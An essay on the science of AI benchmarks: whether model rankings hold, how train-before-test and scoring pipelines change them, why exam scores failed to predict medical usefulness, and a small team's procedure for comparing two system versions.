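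*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that years of competition on public test sets made models' scores unreliable, but their ranking stayed reliable. Statistics textbooks tell researchers to lock test data away because repeated use should make the scores worthless. Machine learning researchers ignored this advice and put their test sets online.

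The evidence comes from image recognition, where models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the much larger ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht et al. (2019) rebuilt the tests for both benchmarks with new images. Accuracy fell on both, by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but a model that had improved on the old test improved even more on the new one. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it, matching only its size. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

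Hardt concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are what benchmarks contribute to science. Nobody needed a theory of visual recognition to get them.

### Does the order hold for language models?

Hardt's own answer is that it often doesn't. Developers train language models on huge collections of web text, so one model may simply have had more practice at the kind of question in the test. Leaderboards also combine many tasks, and some ways of combining them are fragile. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's place on three tasks. Model A comes first on two and second on the third, and model B does the reverse, so A leads. Now add two weak models that beat A on the third task and nothing else. A drops to fourth place there, and B takes the overall lead, although neither A nor B has changed. (The example is invented. A leaderboard that averages accuracies avoids this particular problem.)

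Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much 24 benchmarks disagree when ranking 61 models. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two benchmarks put every pair of models in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half the pairs. The average was 0.52, which means agreement on about 76% of pairs. Benchmarks of the same subject agreed only slightly more, with an average of 0.55 in mathematics.

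They then gave every model the same extra training on each benchmark's own practice data before testing it. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the average tau reached 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order. This is good evidence that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement, at least among models of up to 14 billion parameters, the largest they tested. *Leaderboard Incentives* supports the same remedy with a mathematical argument. Under current rules, there is no stable outcome, because some developer can always do better by changing its strategy. If the organisers tune every model before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one stable outcome, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

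The remedy requires training data for every task and a way to train every model, which outsiders often lack for commercial systems. It also changes what the benchmark estimates, from how well a model works as delivered to how well it could work after some training. The new estimate is the right one for a company that plans to adapt a model, but not for someone who will use it as delivered.

Scoring rules can also change a ranking. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks that both test models on rating software vulnerabilities and identifying attackers, but have incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers. The same ten models ranked quite differently on the two benchmarks, with a tau of 0.29 for rating vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers.

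### What a ranking still assumes

Jo and Wilson anticipate the engineering view and accept that rough benchmarks are legitimate. But they argue that anyone who uses one has already decided which differences between systems matter and which are noise, and that writing those decisions down need not slow anyone's work.

Hardt's remedy, training every model before the test, illustrates Jo and Wilson's point. It treats practice at the task as noise and the capacity to learn it as what counts. That is a small theory of capability, and a reasonable one, though a buyer could reasonably reject it. It fits in a sentence and needs no latent variable. The evidence supports Jo and Wilson on the need to state assumptions, but it doesn't show that everyone who ranks systems needs a formal measurement model. Their own experiment, where accuracy and item response theory gave much the same order, also suggests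 that a formal model isn't always needed.

A stable ranking also doesn't justify conclusions that depend on how far apart the models are. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses an item response scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how fast the price of a given level of AI capability is falling. The main estimate is about 40% a year, or 0.51 in logarithms. When Zhu dropped six benchmarks with signs of possible contamination, the models stayed in almost exactly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But the estimated rate of decline fell by 0.40 and 0.51 under two of the three ways of handling measurement error. Under the third it fell by 0.17, too little to distinguish from no change. The suspect benchmarks had stretched the distances between models, and a price index depends on those distances.

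### Can a predictor do without a construct?

Another objection is that neither rankings nor constructs matter. A hospital wants to know whether patients will be better off, and it would use a number that predicts this even if nobody could say what the number measures.

Some methods can predict benchmark scores or human preferences without requiring anyone to define reasoning. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a program that estimates a model's missing benchmark scores from the ones it already has. When half of each model's scores were hidden, the typical error was below 15% for 35 of 49 benchmarks. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) adjusts existing benchmarks to better predict which models people prefer, and the adjusted versions also worked for larger models that weren't used in the adjustment.

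But a benchmark that predicts scores on other benchmarks, or people's preferences, may not predict results in use. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK. The study used ten medical scenarios, and participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group didn't. Although language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, Bean, Payne and colleagues conclude that people are better off with an online search or their own judgement.

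The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes replied with misleading or wrong information. Simulated conversations hadn't predicted these problems either. All three models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. But an exam question supplies every relevant symptom, so a perfect exam score couldn't show whether a model would ask for missing ones.

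Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often failed to be reliably useful. We can't infer how common such failures are from a collection of documented cases.

Jo and Wilson agree that results in use are the final test. They see an explicit theory as a complement that makes clear what a score is supposed to predict. The medical study suggests how this might work. A specification of "helping a patient decide what to do" would have had to list getting the facts from the patient as a sub-skill, and a reader could then have noticed that the exam doesn't test it. But this is easy to say in hindsight, and nobody has shown that evaluators who write specifications predict real outcomes better than those who don't.

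The case for doing without a theory is strongest when there is plenty of outcome data. A company that has handled 50,000 customer queries, and knows which ones went well, can check any predictor against them and needs very little theory. This doesn't work for rare harms. If a system has gone through 1,000 independent uses without a serious incident, the company can rule out only an incident rate above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At a million uses a month, that would still allow 3,000 incidents a month. To promise fewer before release, the company has to argue from something other than this record, and its argument will rest on a theory of how the harm occurs.

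### Are the theories good enough to use?

The objection I find hardest to dismiss would be that the theories aren't ready.

 

Jo and Wilson concede that the available theories came from research on human thinking and may be wrong or incomplete for AI. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) lists why benchmark scores are all correlated as an open question, though Epoch's own capability index depends on that correlation. A formal model built on such uncertain theories may measure an ability that doesn't exist and still report an estimate to two decimal places, with a confidence interval.

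In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models on commonsense benchmarks, some of which specifically target social or physical common sense, and on eight other tasks that call for the same kinds of knowledge. If the sub-skills were real and separate, a social benchmark should have been the best predictor of the social tasks, but this was rarely the case. After controlling for model size and general ability, the commonsense benchmarks gave their most consistent predictions for just two of the eight tasks. The models were fairly small and some tasks had few questions, but these results would give an evaluator little reason to assign each sub-skill its own latent variable.

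This is a strong argument against elaborate models, and Jo and Wilson themselves warn against imposing a structure that nothing justifies, but it is a much weaker argument against writing the assumptions down. A plain average also rests on a theory, and leaving that theory unstated doesn't make it more mature. The evaluator of the word problems had a crude theory, but it was explicit enough to be tested, and it failed when irrelevant sentences cut success to 55%.

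The remaining worry is that good items are expensive and don't last. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* gives GPQA as an example of a durable benchmark. Many experts reviewed each question, and models took about two years to saturate it. LLM judges can't remove the expense. Hardt reports that when the system under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction saves no more than half of the human marking.

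Some of the work outlasts the models. When systems can solve every eight-step problem, the evaluator can write twelve-step ones from the same specification, and METR has replaced many of its tasks while keeping its definition of a time horizon. Estimates of item difficulty go out of date sooner, because different items may be hard for a new generation of systems. A theory can also stop being valid as systems change. Epoch AI points out that tests before release can't set an upper limit on what a system can do if it learns from repeated attempts, although Epoch's own test of this, a long strategy game, has so far found little such learning.

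### Which uses need more theory?

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes benchmarks used as a compass, which only have to point in the right direction, from those used as a certificate, which have to justify trust in a system. The two uses also differ in who bears the consequences of mistakes. A development team that misreads a benchmark usually wastes its own time, but an unready system that passes a safety test can harm people who had no say in the test. A product team can also run a pilot before it commits, while a regulator often can't.

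| Use | What the score has to get right | Theory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two versions for one known task | Their order on that task | A description of the task and the conditions |
| Ranking many developers' systems | The order, even if some trained for the test | A decision about whether such training counts |
| Forecasting success on familiar work | The success rate on that work | Little, if there are enough recorded outcomes to check against |
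| Claiming that a system reasons well in general | The level of a construct | A definition, predictions that could fail, and tests of rival explanations |
| Extrapolating to new or longer tasks | How success changes beyond the data | An account of what makes tasks hard |
| Setting a safety threshold | The level near the threshold, including under the worst conditions | All of the above, plus an account of how the capability leads to harm |

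A safety ranking is a poor substitute for the last row. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranks 13 models under different combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The safest model was always among the three ranked lowest for unsafe answers, but one model in the middle moved across nine positions. Models in the middle are the ones that buyers and regulators most need to compare closely.

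### A reduced procedure for a small team

Suppose a team of two has to choose between an old and a new version of a system that solves arithmetic word problems. They have a few days. (All the numbers are invented.)

1. They write a one-page specification. It names the task, the prompt, the tools, what counts as success and the decision that depends on the result. If they would rather reuse public questions than write their own, a search tool such as *BenchBrowser* (2026) can find the relevant ones in more than 20 benchmarks. It can also expose gaps. For the use "writing programming functions", most of what it found was in Python.

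2. They use the simplest model, plain accuracy, and run both versions on the same 100 problems. The new version solves 78 and the old one 70. Only the new version solves 14 of the problems, and only the old one solves 6. The gap is 8 points with a margin of about ±8.6, so they haven't established that the new version is better. If the two cost the same and switching is easy, they can still sensibly pick the new one.

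3. They check 30 problems, chosen at random, by solving them without the answer key. Finding no faults is reassuring, but up to about 10% of the whole set could still be faulty.

4. They test one rival explanation, that the new version is no better at arithmetic and merely formats its answers in a way the parser can read. This means reading the 52 answers that the parser marked wrong. Five of the old version's 30 turn out to be correct, and none of the new version's 22, so the gap shrinks to 3 points. If their product needs the strict format, the original 8 points are still the relevant figure.

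5. They report one alternative analysis, chosen before they saw the results. For instance, they could reweight the problems to match the mix of chain lengths in their own product. If the order of the two versions changes, they report both orders.

This is enough for the team's choice. It wouldn't support a claim that the new version reasons better, because the team tested only one rival explanation. It also wouldn't support a forecast for chains longer than any they tried, or a reliable conclusion about a third system from another developer, which may have been trained very differently on such problems. If the sales department later wants to advertise "78% accuracy", the team should refuse until someone has done the longer evaluation, because none of the five steps was designed to get that number right.
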